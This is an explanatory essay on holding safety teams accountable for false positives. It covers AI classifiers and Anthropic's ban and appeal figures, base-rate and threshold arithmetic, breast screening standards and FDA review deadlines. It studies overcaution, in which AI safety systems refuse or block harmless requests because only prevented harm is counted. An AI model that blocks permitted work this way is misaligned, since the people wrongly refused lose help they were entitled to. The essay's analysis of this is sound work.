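# How safety teams can be held accountable for false positives

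## Why counting only prevented harm leads to overcaution

Many organisations have a safety team that tries to stop harmful things from getting through, such as payments with stolen cards at a bank, weapons at an airport, or requests to an AI model for help with an attack. Safety teams can't separate harmful cases from harmless ones perfectly, so they make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless case that the safety system flags, blocks or removes. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful case that the system lets through. A counterweight metric is a measure that an organisation reports beside a team's main success measure, to show the problems caused by pursuing that success too hard. For a safety team, the obvious counterweight is some count of its false positives.

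Suppose a safety team's only metric is the number of harms it stopped this month, and its managers want that number to rise. Blocking another class of requests raises the number if some of them turn out to be harmful and leaves it unchanged if they are all harmless. Since blocking more can never lower the number, the best policy by this measure is to block everything. The team can drift toward that policy without anyone being lazy or cynical, because each new restriction looks sensible on the only evidence they have.

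Real dashboards can be worse than this, because a team often cannot tell which of its blocks stopped a harm and counts all of them instead, so a mistaken block improves the score. For example, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, for January to June 2026. The page doesn't list how many reports proved mistaken, and each mistaken report would raise the total. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists how many users appealed and how many of them won alongside its count of banned accounts, which is a first step toward counting mistaken bans too. Both companies may keep fuller figures for their own use.

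### The two errors in numbers

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, or the share of requests that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000. A separate automated system, called a safety classifier, scores each request for suspicion and blocks those that score above a set threshold.

At its first setting, the classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, a detection rate (the share of harmful requests caught) of 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, is 1%, so it blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 10,094 blocked requests are harmful, which gives a precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) of about 0.9%.

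Now the team moves to a stricter threshold, which catches 99 of the 100 but flags 5% of the harmless requests.

| | First threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 0.2% |

A dashboard that counts only harms stopped shows the change as a rise from 95 to 99. The change also adds 39,996 false positives, roughly 10,000 for each additional harm stopped.

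When harm is rare, a system with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate can be wrong most of the time when it blocks something. Most people expect it to be right most of the time, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a paper on computer security, illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber the sick.

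Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At that false positive rate, cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers the share of genuine alarms only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers the share to about 2%, even with perfect detection. When harmful cases are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which is missing from the one-sided dashboard.

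Base rates this low do occur in AI services. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating the company's election-integrity policies appeared in about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week. That is 20 per million, one-fifth the rate in the invented example and the same rate Axelsson assumed. Per million conversations, a classifier with the first setting's error rates would catch 19 of those 20 and block about 10,000 harmless ones. The estimate is based on a handful of conversations and covers one kind of misuse, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

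False alarms can also damage detection itself. In Axelsson's network, a human security officer investigates each alarm, and he assumed the officer would tolerate a false-alarm share of at most 50%. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills led him to think that even this limit was generous, and that people stop believing the alarm beyond it. The officer has a reason to complain about false alarms because each one wastes the officer's time. A classifier that blocks requests automatically removes this check, because its false alarms waste the user's time instead.

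### Where the threshold should sit

Judging a system by overall accuracy instead of harms stopped creates the opposite problem, because it can favor blocking nothing. The classifier at its first setting makes 10,004 mistakes in a million requests, so it is right about 99% of the time. A system that blocked nothing would make 100 mistakes and be right 99.99% of the time. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that if all errors count equally and harmful cases are rare, treating everything as harmless is often the right thing to do. But errors do not count equally, and in one of their examples, missing a passenger with a bomb is much worse than searching an innocent one.

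A sensible threshold therefore needs a cost for each error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule that follows from choosing the cheaper action on average. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_false the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p exceeds the point at which the two are equal:

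p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the system should block a request when the probability of harm reaches 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, it should block at 1%, and 99 of every 100 requests blocked right at that threshold will be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that can rationally refuse a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. A system is overcautious when its threshold is lower than the relative severity of the two errors justifies, so a large number of false positives does not prove overcaution.

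Under this rule, a team with the one-sided dashboard, which answers only for misses, behaves as if C_false were zero, so its threshold is also zero. Elkan treats this as a defect in the costs themselves, because if the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless case is no higher than the cost of correctly passing it, the optimal policy is to flag everything.

In the worked example, the stricter setting blocks 40,000 more requests, of which four are harmful. The probability of harm in that group is 1 in 10,000, so blocking it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false positive. That may well be true for some harms, but it plainly isn't for spam. The average across all blocks hides this ratio, because the stricter classifier stops about 505 harmless requests for each harmful one overall, but 9,999 for each of the four it adds. Payment companies can measure both kinds of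 error in money, which makes the comparison easier. When a miss could be catastrophic, the probability of harm that justifies blocking falls towards zero, almost regardless of how bad a false positive is.

Applying the rule takes some care, because a classifier's score is not always a probability. Engineers often train on a set with a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic, and Elkan shows how to correct for the difference. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the classifier gives a request a 99% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the true chance is about 1%, assuming that harmful and harmless requests each look the same in training and in traffic. A team that skipped the correction and blocked such requests would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Ling and Sheng instead describe testing different thresholds on past cases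 and keeping the one that does the least total harm. This method needs the classifier only to rank cases in the right order, but it also requires knowing which past cases were harmful, and that is often unknown for blocked cases.

### Why misses attract attention and false positives do not

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account that appeared to break its rules on violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not refer the user to the police. Canadian police allege that eight months later the 18-year-old who had held the account killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The classifier had detected the account, and the miss happened at the second, higher threshold for telling the police.

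Within weeks, four Canadian ministers met with OpenAI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for AI that OpenAI had already made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would now refer the same account if it found it. The letter also commits OpenAI to strengthening the criteria further and periodically reassessing the thresholds of its automated systems. Lawsuits followed, and Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported for NPR on suits alleging that the company's global affairs team had overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Later in September, British Columbia was also suing the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

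All of this pressure is towards a lower threshold, as might be expected after eight deaths. O'Leary's letter mentions the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly and promises transparency about reports to the police, but it does not promise a count of the harmless people among those reported. If the more flexible criteria lead the police to visit a novelist over a violent draft, that is a false positive, but the novelist is unlikely to be able to raise it with four ministers.

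Most false positives are hard to notice. When an AI model refuses to answer a question, the person may rephrase it, try a competitor or give up, and in each case the safety team sees only that the conversation ended. Even a person who complains cannot easily prove what they would have done with the answer.

Statisticians call the underlying problem selective labels. As Wei (2020) explains in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, the outcome of a case becomes visible only if the case is accepted. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it grants bail. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients,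 estimates of the first test's accuracy can be wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) includes social media content moderation among the fields with this problem.

A safety team learns about some of the harmful cases it missed through victims, complaints and news stories, but it doesn't learn about its false positives, so it corrects its threshold only toward more caution. The team can't fix this by studying the cases it let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit scoring in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants. AI companies are somewhat better placed than courts, because the text of a blocked request survives and a reviewer can read it later. The reviewer can judge whether the request looked harmless, but not what the person meant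 to do with the answer.

Appeals provide a little of the missing information, as Anthropic's figures on banned accounts show. The 2025 figures come from the company's own pages, Anthropic (2025) for the first half of the year and the *Transparency Hub* of January 2026 for the second. The 2026 figures are second-hand, from *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 about an update that Anthropic published in July. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the company reversed.

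| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | about 10.5% |

The low success rate of appeals doesn't show whether the company bans too many people. 新智元 takes it as a sign that the company would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than let one offender through, but accurate bans would also produce few successful appeals. The number of false positives in early 2026 could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and about 1.2 million. The lower figure is right if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and the higher one is right if the 96% of bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often as the appealed ones. The range is this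 wide because someone running fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may not bother. To narrow it, the company would have to re-examine a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

### Paired indicators and unmeasured work

Managers faced the problem of one-sided measures long before AI companies did. In a passage from *High Output Management*, reproduced on the web page *LEADERSHIP LIBRARY*, Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, compared following an indicator to riding a bicycle, where the rider tends to steer towards whatever he is looking at. A manager who starts to watch inventory levels will drive them down, which is good until the warehouse can no longer meet a change in demand. Grove recommended pairing indicators so that "both effect and counter-effect are measured". In the inventory example, also quoted in *'High Output Management' by Andrew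 S. Grove* (2016), the manager watches shortages as well and stops cutting inventory when they rise.

The product executive Giff Constable applies the idea more widely in *Every Critical Metric Needs a Counter Metric*. One of his examples is a marketing team that meets its target for sales leads by collecting poor ones, which then waste the sales team's time. He suggests that anyone setting a target ask how people might game it and what they might neglect while pursuing it in good faith. The second question matters more for safety teams, because they seldom cheat but have a strong incentive to overlook the people they stop by mistake.

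Pairing works when the organisation can count the counter-effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what an employer should do when it cannot. In their model a worker divides effort between tasks that all matter to the employer, and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to measured performance. One of their examples is a teacher. Standardised tests measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking. Where effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome, a bonus for test scores draws the teacher away from everything the tests leave out. If the measure of the first task is free of random error, the best rate for the bonus is

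B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. C12 is how much extra effort on one task raises the burden of further effort on the other, and C22 is how steeply the burden of further effort on the unmeasured task rises with the effort already spent on it. Each extra unit of measured work therefore displaces C12/C22 units of unmeasured work. The employer should subtract the value of this displaced work from the value of the measured work, and the result can be zero or negative.

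Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract of this type pays a flat fee and no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes that people will do some good work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most professionals.

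In a safety team, detection is like the test scores, and care for harmless users is like the rest of the teaching. The team is in a worse position than the teacher in one way, because the teacher has to work harder to raise the scores, while the team can raise its detection rate just by moving a threshold. The resulting harm falls on people outside the organization, and adding staff would not fix the problem.

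When false positives are hard to count, the model supports rewarding detection less strongly. It also supports putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. That division is awkward for a threshold, because even if one person answers for detection and another for false positives, somebody still has to choose the single setting.

### Four questions to put to each case

Breast screening programmes, drug regulators, airports, payment companies, social media platforms and AI labs all produce both false positives and false negatives, but they have handled these errors very differently.

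- What does the organisation count? It may publish only its catches, or its appeals, or an estimate of every false positive, including the ones that nobody complained about.
- Who counts it? A team that grades its own blocks has the most information and also the strongest reason to find that they were correct.
- Who bears the cost of a false positive? If the organisation loses money or customers, it has a motive to look. Costs that fall on strangers can go unrecorded for years.
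- Who can change the threshold? A careful count of false positives alters nothing if the people who read it have no power over the setting.

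## How breast cancer screening reports false alarms beside detection

Breast cancer screening programmes X-ray large numbers of women who have no symptoms, hoping to find cancers early enough to treat them well. Almost all of these women are healthy, so false positives far outnumber cancers. But the programmes learn about most of their mistakes. Women who are flagged go on to further tests, which usually settle whether they have cancer. Missed cancers are usually found later, when the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening. The programmes can therefore record both kinds of error and set limits on them.

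### What a false alarm costs

Screening starts with a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In many European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine the images independently and then resolve any disagreement. If something looks suspicious, the programme calls the woman back for more images. If those don't settle the question, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy), usually with a needle but occasionally by surgery. American radiologists may instead ask her to return in six months to see whether a probably harmless finding has changed.

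*Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) cites American figures in which 12% of digital mammograms lead to a call-back and 4.4% of those call-backs lead to a cancer diagnosis. At these rates, radiologists call back 120 of every 1,000 women screened, and about five of those 120 are diagnosed with cancer.

The harms of a false alarm fall on the other 115 women. Each needs another appointment, which can mean lost work and, in the United States, a bill. They also worry, though researchers disagree about how long this lasts. Ho and colleagues describe distress that may be transient, while *Factors associated with false-positive mammography at first screen in an Asian population* cites studies in which anxiety persisted for one to three years. A biopsy can cause pain, infection and scarring. A six-month follow-up sometimes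 spares a woman a needless biopsy, but it prolongs the uncertainty and adds radiation.

### The paired standards

England's NHS Breast Screening Programme sets an "acceptable" level for each measure and usually a stricter "achievable" one. The table lists the main levels from *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, updated in September 2024.

| Measure | Acceptable | Achievable |
|---|---|---|
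| Call-back rate, first screening | under 9% | under 7% |
| Call-back rate, later screenings | under 4% | under 3% |
| Precision of call-backs, first screening | at least 8% | at least 12% |
| Precision of call-backs, later screenings | at least 24% | at least 33% |
| Surgical biopsies that find no cancer, first screening | under 1.5 per 1,000 women | under 1.0 |
| Surgical biopsies that find no cancer, later screenings | under 1.0 per 1,000 women | under 0.75 |
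| Invasive cancers found, divided by the number expected | at least 1.00 | at least 1.20 |
| Invasive cancers appearing less than 1 year after a screening | under 0.65 per 1,000 women | none set |
| The same, 1 to 2 years after | under 1.40 per 1,000 women | none set |
| The same, 2 to 3 years after | under 1.65 per 1,000 women | none set |

Invasive cancers have spread into the surrounding breast tissue. The expected number comes from an older Swedish trial, adjusted for women's ages and raised by 20% because breast cancer has become more common. The last three rows cover interval cancers, which appear between screenings. These are the programme's closest count of missed cancers, although some were not yet visible at the time of the mammogram.

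A service that neglects one measure tends to fail another. If it calls back far more women, it will find more cancers but exceed the call-back limit, and its precision will fall. Calling back only the most obvious cases will keep its precision high, but it will find too few cancers and more will appear between screenings.

A service exactly at the acceptable limits for later screenings would call back 40 of every 1,000 women and find cancer in 9.6 of them, so about 30 would have a false alarm. At the achievable levels, it would call back 30, find 9.9 cancers and cause about 20 false alarms. Meeting the stricter levels therefore means finding slightly more cancers with a third fewer false alarms. To do both, a service has to read the images better, not just move its threshold.

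The limits allow about 11 false alarms for each cancer found at a woman's first screening, compared with three at later ones. Readers have no earlier images to compare at the first screening, so they find it harder to tell an unusual but healthy breast from one that has changed.

*Breast screening supporting information* explains that the programme lowered the call-back limit for first screenings from 10% to 9% on the basis of the lower quartile of data for 2016 to 2019. Because the limit reflects what services were already achieving, nobody had to decide how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth, the ratio that Elkan's threshold rule requires. Such a limit can bring a poor service into line with the others, but it can't show whether all services call back too many women or too few.

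A screening service can also recall too few women. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* describes research on NHS data in which lower recall rates went with more interval cancers. Burnside, one of the researchers, saw this as evidence for a minimum recall rate as well as a maximum. The English standards set no minimum and rely on the count of interval cancers to show when a service recalls too few women. This takes years, because the cancers can take up to three years to appear and the standards advise combining at least three years of data before judging a single service.

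Each service submits and publishes most of its own figures. According to PHE Screening's *Consolidated breast screening standards published* (2017), the programme's quality assurance service and the commissioners, who buy screening for the NHS, use the standards to monitor performance. Northern Ireland goes further by publishing a colour-coded comparison of its screening units. In HSCNI's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026), the units' call-back rates at first screenings range from 3.7% to 6.3%, all within the achievable level.

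### Judging a single reader

Auditors also look at individual readers, because a service's average can hide one who calls back twice as many women as the others. The main American guide, the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025), has a new table that lists acceptable ranges beside national results. A panel of expert radiologists chose the ranges, but the College's public summary of the changes doesn't print the new numbers. An older American range for the call-back rate is 5% to 12%, and Diagnostic Imaging's *The mammography sweet spot recall rate is lower than suggested* reports that some researchers think this range allows too many call-backs. Unlike the English limit, it has a minimum, so a reader who calls back fewer than 5% of women also falls outside it.

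The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), an American research network, compares readers with such ranges. BCSC's *Performance Measures* covers 165 radiologists who each read at least 1,000 screening examinations by tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, between 2011 and 2021. Of these radiologists, 96.4% were within the acceptable range for the number of cancers found, but only 71.5% were within it for call-backs and 57.6% for the precision of call-backs. Some of those outside the call-back range may have called back too few women instead of too many. Still, readers fell outside the ranges that depend on false alarms more often than the range for cancers found, as one would expect if they fear a missed cancer most.

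Auditors can misjudge a radiologist if they look at these measures one at a time. A radiologist who calls back 13% of women and finds an exceptional number of cancers may be doing better than one who calls back 11% and finds few. AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* reports that biostatistician Diana Miglioretti and her colleagues revised their benchmarks and proposed combined criteria, partly because they had received comments that the benchmarks "can't be taken separately".

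Chance also makes it hard to judge individual readers. According to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, the middle 80% of American readers find between 2.4 and 7.0 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, with a median of 4.4. In any 1,000 mammograms, chance alone will lead a reader of median ability to find one cancer or none about 7% of the time, and a reader at the bottom of that range to find four or more about 22% of the time. The paper therefore proposes comparing the benchmark with a reader's whole confidence interval, the range of rates consistent with their results. By a simple approximation, a median reader would need about 4,000 mammograms to show that their rate is above 2.4 per 1,000.

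Auditors can tell that a reader calls back too many women long before they can be confident that the reader misses too many cancers, because call-backs are common. A reader who calls back 100 women in 1,000, for example, has a true call-back rate within about two percentage points of 10%.

Readers outside the range mostly receive education, such as the additional training mentioned in AuntMinnie's article. In England, *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* sets out the programme's expectations of staff for detection and false positives. Services also review their call-back rates with and without new readers, who tend to call back more women. Readers study old mammograms from women who later developed interval cancers, and *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* describes how this has helped them recognise small cancers with very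 subtle signs. Because this exercise teaches readers about missed cancers, on its own it could lead them to call back more women, but the call-back limit restricts this.

American law was slower to cover false alarms. BCSC's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography* describes a federal rule that required facilities to audit outcomes only for mammograms judged suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer, though many facilities audited more. This left out most false positives, because most women who are called back are cleared by extra images before anyone recommends a biopsy. Amendments that took effect in 2024 added the call-back rate to the required audit.

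### False alarms over ten years

Women attend screening many times, so their chance of ever having a false positive is higher than the 8% or 9% rate for a single screening. Ho and colleagues estimated this cumulative risk using almost 3 million mammograms from about 900,000 American women aged 40 to 79. They counted a call-back as a false positive if the woman had no cancer diagnosis within a year and before her next screening. The table shows the share of women who would have at least one false positive of each kind in ten years of standard digital mammography.

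| At least one false positive in ten years | Screened every year | Screened every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | 56.3% | 38.1% |
| Advice to return in six months | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Recommendation for a biopsy | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Simple compounding gives nearly the same answer. At yearly screenings, 8.2% of digital mammograms led to a false call-back. If each carried that risk independently, a woman's chance of getting through ten without a false alarm would be 0.918 to the tenth power, or about 43%. The real false-alarm rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because Ho and colleagues left out each woman's first mammogram, when radiologists call back about one in five.

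Tomosynthesis lowered the ten-year risk of a false call-back from 56.3% to 49.6% with yearly screening. Screening every two years instead of yearly lowered it to 38.1% without new equipment. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two schedules had similar benefits for most women, though some at high risk of advanced cancer may do better with yearly screening. So a programme that counts false positives over a woman's whole time in screening may find that the best remedy is to test less often, which people would overlook if they only debated thresholds.

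European women have fewer false alarms than American women. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* gives European women an estimated 20% risk of a false positive over ten screenings, one every two years from age 50 to 69. For American women screened every two years, it gives a risk of 42% after ten years, which is about twice the European risk from half as many mammograms.

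False alarms can also reduce later screening. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) summarises a study of more than 3.5 million American mammograms. After a correct all-clear, 77% of women returned for screening within 30 months, compared with 67% after a mistaken recommendation for a biopsy and 61% after an unnecessary recommendation to come back in six months. Among women who received that six-month advice after two screenings in a row, 56% returned.

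The false alarms may not have caused all of this difference. The Hospitalist notes that women could have gone to facilities outside the study, which would make them look like dropouts. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, a Dutch study, followed 13,597 women after a false alarm. It found that 81.2% returned to the screening programme, or 91.3% including those who were having mammograms at a hospital instead. Some of the American women with six-month follow-ups may likewise have moved to another kind of monitoring. But the Dutch women were less likely to return if the false alarm came at their first screening or led to an invasive test, which suggests that the experience itself puts some women off.

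Women who have had a false positive have more reason than most to keep attending screening. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, a Swedish study, found that 11.3% of women with a false positive developed breast cancer over the next 20 years, compared with 7.3% of similar women without one. If a false alarm keeps a woman away from screening, it can lead to a missed cancer years later, so even a safety team that cared only about detection would have a reason to count false positives.

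### Overdiagnosis

The women in these figures turned out not to have cancer. Overdiagnosis is a different harm, in which screening finds a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. The biopsy result is correct, but she may have surgery, radiotherapy or drug treatment that does not benefit her.

None of the paired measures reveals overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success, raising both the number of cancers found and the precision of call-backs. The NHS sets a minimum detection rate for non-invasive cancers, abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue, of 0.5 per 1,000 women at first screenings and 0.6 at later ones. According to the standard, some experts see many of these findings as overdiagnosis, and no firm evidence shows that detecting them reduces deaths. The programme advises finding as many as possible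 until trials settle the matter. For this one harm, it has the same one-sided incentive as a team that counts only its catches.

No single patient's record can reveal overdiagnosis. Suppose screening finds a small tumour in a woman of 60, surgeons remove it, and she dies of heart disease at 85. The operation may have saved her from a fatal cancer at 68, or the tumour may have been harmless, and her record would be the same either way. Doctors could have found out only by leaving the tumour alone, and they treat nearly all the cancers they find.

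Researchers therefore have to compare groups. If screening only found cancers earlier, an unscreened group would eventually have just as many diagnoses, so any lasting excess in the screened group is overdiagnosis. Suppose that in a trial, 110 screened women and 90 unscreened women are diagnosed during the screening years, and that the totals long afterwards are 170 and 160. A researcher who compared the groups when screening ended would attribute 20 of the 110 cancers, or 18%, to overdiagnosis. The lasting excess is only 10, which is 9% of the cancers diagnosed in the screened group during the screening years, or 6% of all those diagnosed in that group by the end.

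Published estimates of overdiagnosis run from close to zero to about half of the cancers diagnosed in screened women, and much of the spread comes from differences in method. An independent panel reviewing British screening in 2012 calculated both 11% and 19% from the same trials, depending on whether it divided the excess cancers in the screened group by all later cancers or only by those diagnosed during the screening years. Estimates also differ in whether they include non-invasive cancers. Without a randomised comparison group, researchers have to guess how many cancers would have occurred without screening, at a time when breast cancer was becoming more common anyway.

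### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

A Swedish trial, MASAI, compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, software was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to help them spot suspicious areas. The table combines the final results with the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the number of cancers found from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

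| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, while the false positive rate was 1.5% in both, or about 800 women in each. The second rate matters because radiologists can find more cancers just by calling back more women, and here the AI group found more without more false alarms. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the share of called-back women who had cancer was also higher with AI, at 28.3% compared with 24.8%. Radiologists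 also had 44% less reading to do. Any health service would be tempted to adopt software that saves so much work, which makes it more important to know that neither missed cancers nor false alarms increased.

Reporting only false positives can be just as misleading. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested another AI system on 2,257 old mammograms that human readers had flagged. At one threshold, the system would have prevented 30% of the false call-backs, roughly 600 of them, and raised precision from 12.8% to 16.5%. It would also have cut the detection rate from 96.7% to 91.1%, missing 17 more of the 305 cancerous growths. The system would have avoided about 35 false call-backs for each additional miss, which is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 35 times as bad as a false call-back.

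The Swedish trial recorded 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result does not show that AI support reduces them. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result was within that limit.

Multiplying the rates by the group sizes gives about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the other 64 or so were therefore probably either cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or overdiagnosed ones. The expert panel favours the first explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph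 nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found a higher detection rate for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones, the type more often suspected of being overdiagnosed. But a small invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if AI support mainly found cancers sooner, the women in that group should have fewer left to find.

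## How review deadlines changed drug approval

Breast screening programmes find out about most of their false alarms through follow-up tests, but a drug regulator has no such test for a drug it keeps off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug, mostly on evidence from trials the companies run. If it approves a harmful drug, patients fall ill and someone eventually notices. But some people die of a disease that a good drug would have treated if the FDA had not refused or delayed it, and nothing connects their deaths to the decision.

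For the FDA, a false positive is a good drug that it refuses or delays, and a miss is a harmful or useless drug that it approves. Statisticians who work on drug trials use "false positive" the other way round, because they call a result positive when it suggests that the drug works.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug. President Kennedy gave her a medal. In October 1962 Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The law also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected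 within a set time.

Kelsey was right to delay thalidomide, but the same caution can hold back good drugs. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, says patients who die for lack of these drugs lie in an "invisible graveyard", while newspapers can name the victims of a bad approval. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also argues that fear of blame for harm from approved products has made the FDA too cautious.

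Beginning in the 1970s, critics compared the United States with countries where some new drugs went on sale years earlier, a gap they called the drug lag. The comparison provided some of the missing evidence, because patients abroad were already taking drugs that Americans could not get. If a drug saves 5,000 lives a year, a two-year delay results in 10,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. But patients in those countries also received harmful drugs earlier, including thalidomide, so the drug lag alone doesn't show that the FDA was too slow.

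*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that these critics mostly complained about slow approvals, not refusals. Patients harmed by delays also had better advocates than most people harmed by false positives. Patients with a serious disease know they are waiting for a treatment, and some had organised politically. Drug companies also have a reason to push for faster approval, because they lose sales every month a drug is delayed. But they are only partly reliable as advocates for patients, since they also profit when a drug that doesn't work is approved.

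### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, companies pay fees towards the review of their drugs, and the FDA commits to deciding a set share of applications by a deadline. The FDA and the industry negotiate these goals, and Congress renews the act every five years. Carpenter and colleagues point out that if the FDA kept missing its deadlines, it would risk losing tens of millions of dollars that pay for its staff.

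FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets the current goals, which require the agency to decide 90% of each main type of application on time. Priority applications are for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments. The table also gives the results for applications received in fiscal year 2024, from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

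| Application | Deadline | Decided on time |
|---|---|---|
| New active ingredient or biological product, priority | 6 months after filing | 38 of 40 |
| New active ingredient or biological product, standard | 10 months after filing | 27 of 29 |
| Other new drug, priority | 6 months after receipt | 9 of 9 |
| Other new drug, standard | 10 months after receipt | 46 of 47 |

For the first two rows, the review period starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the company waits about eight months or a year in total. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for that year, including those for resubmissions and changes to approved drugs.

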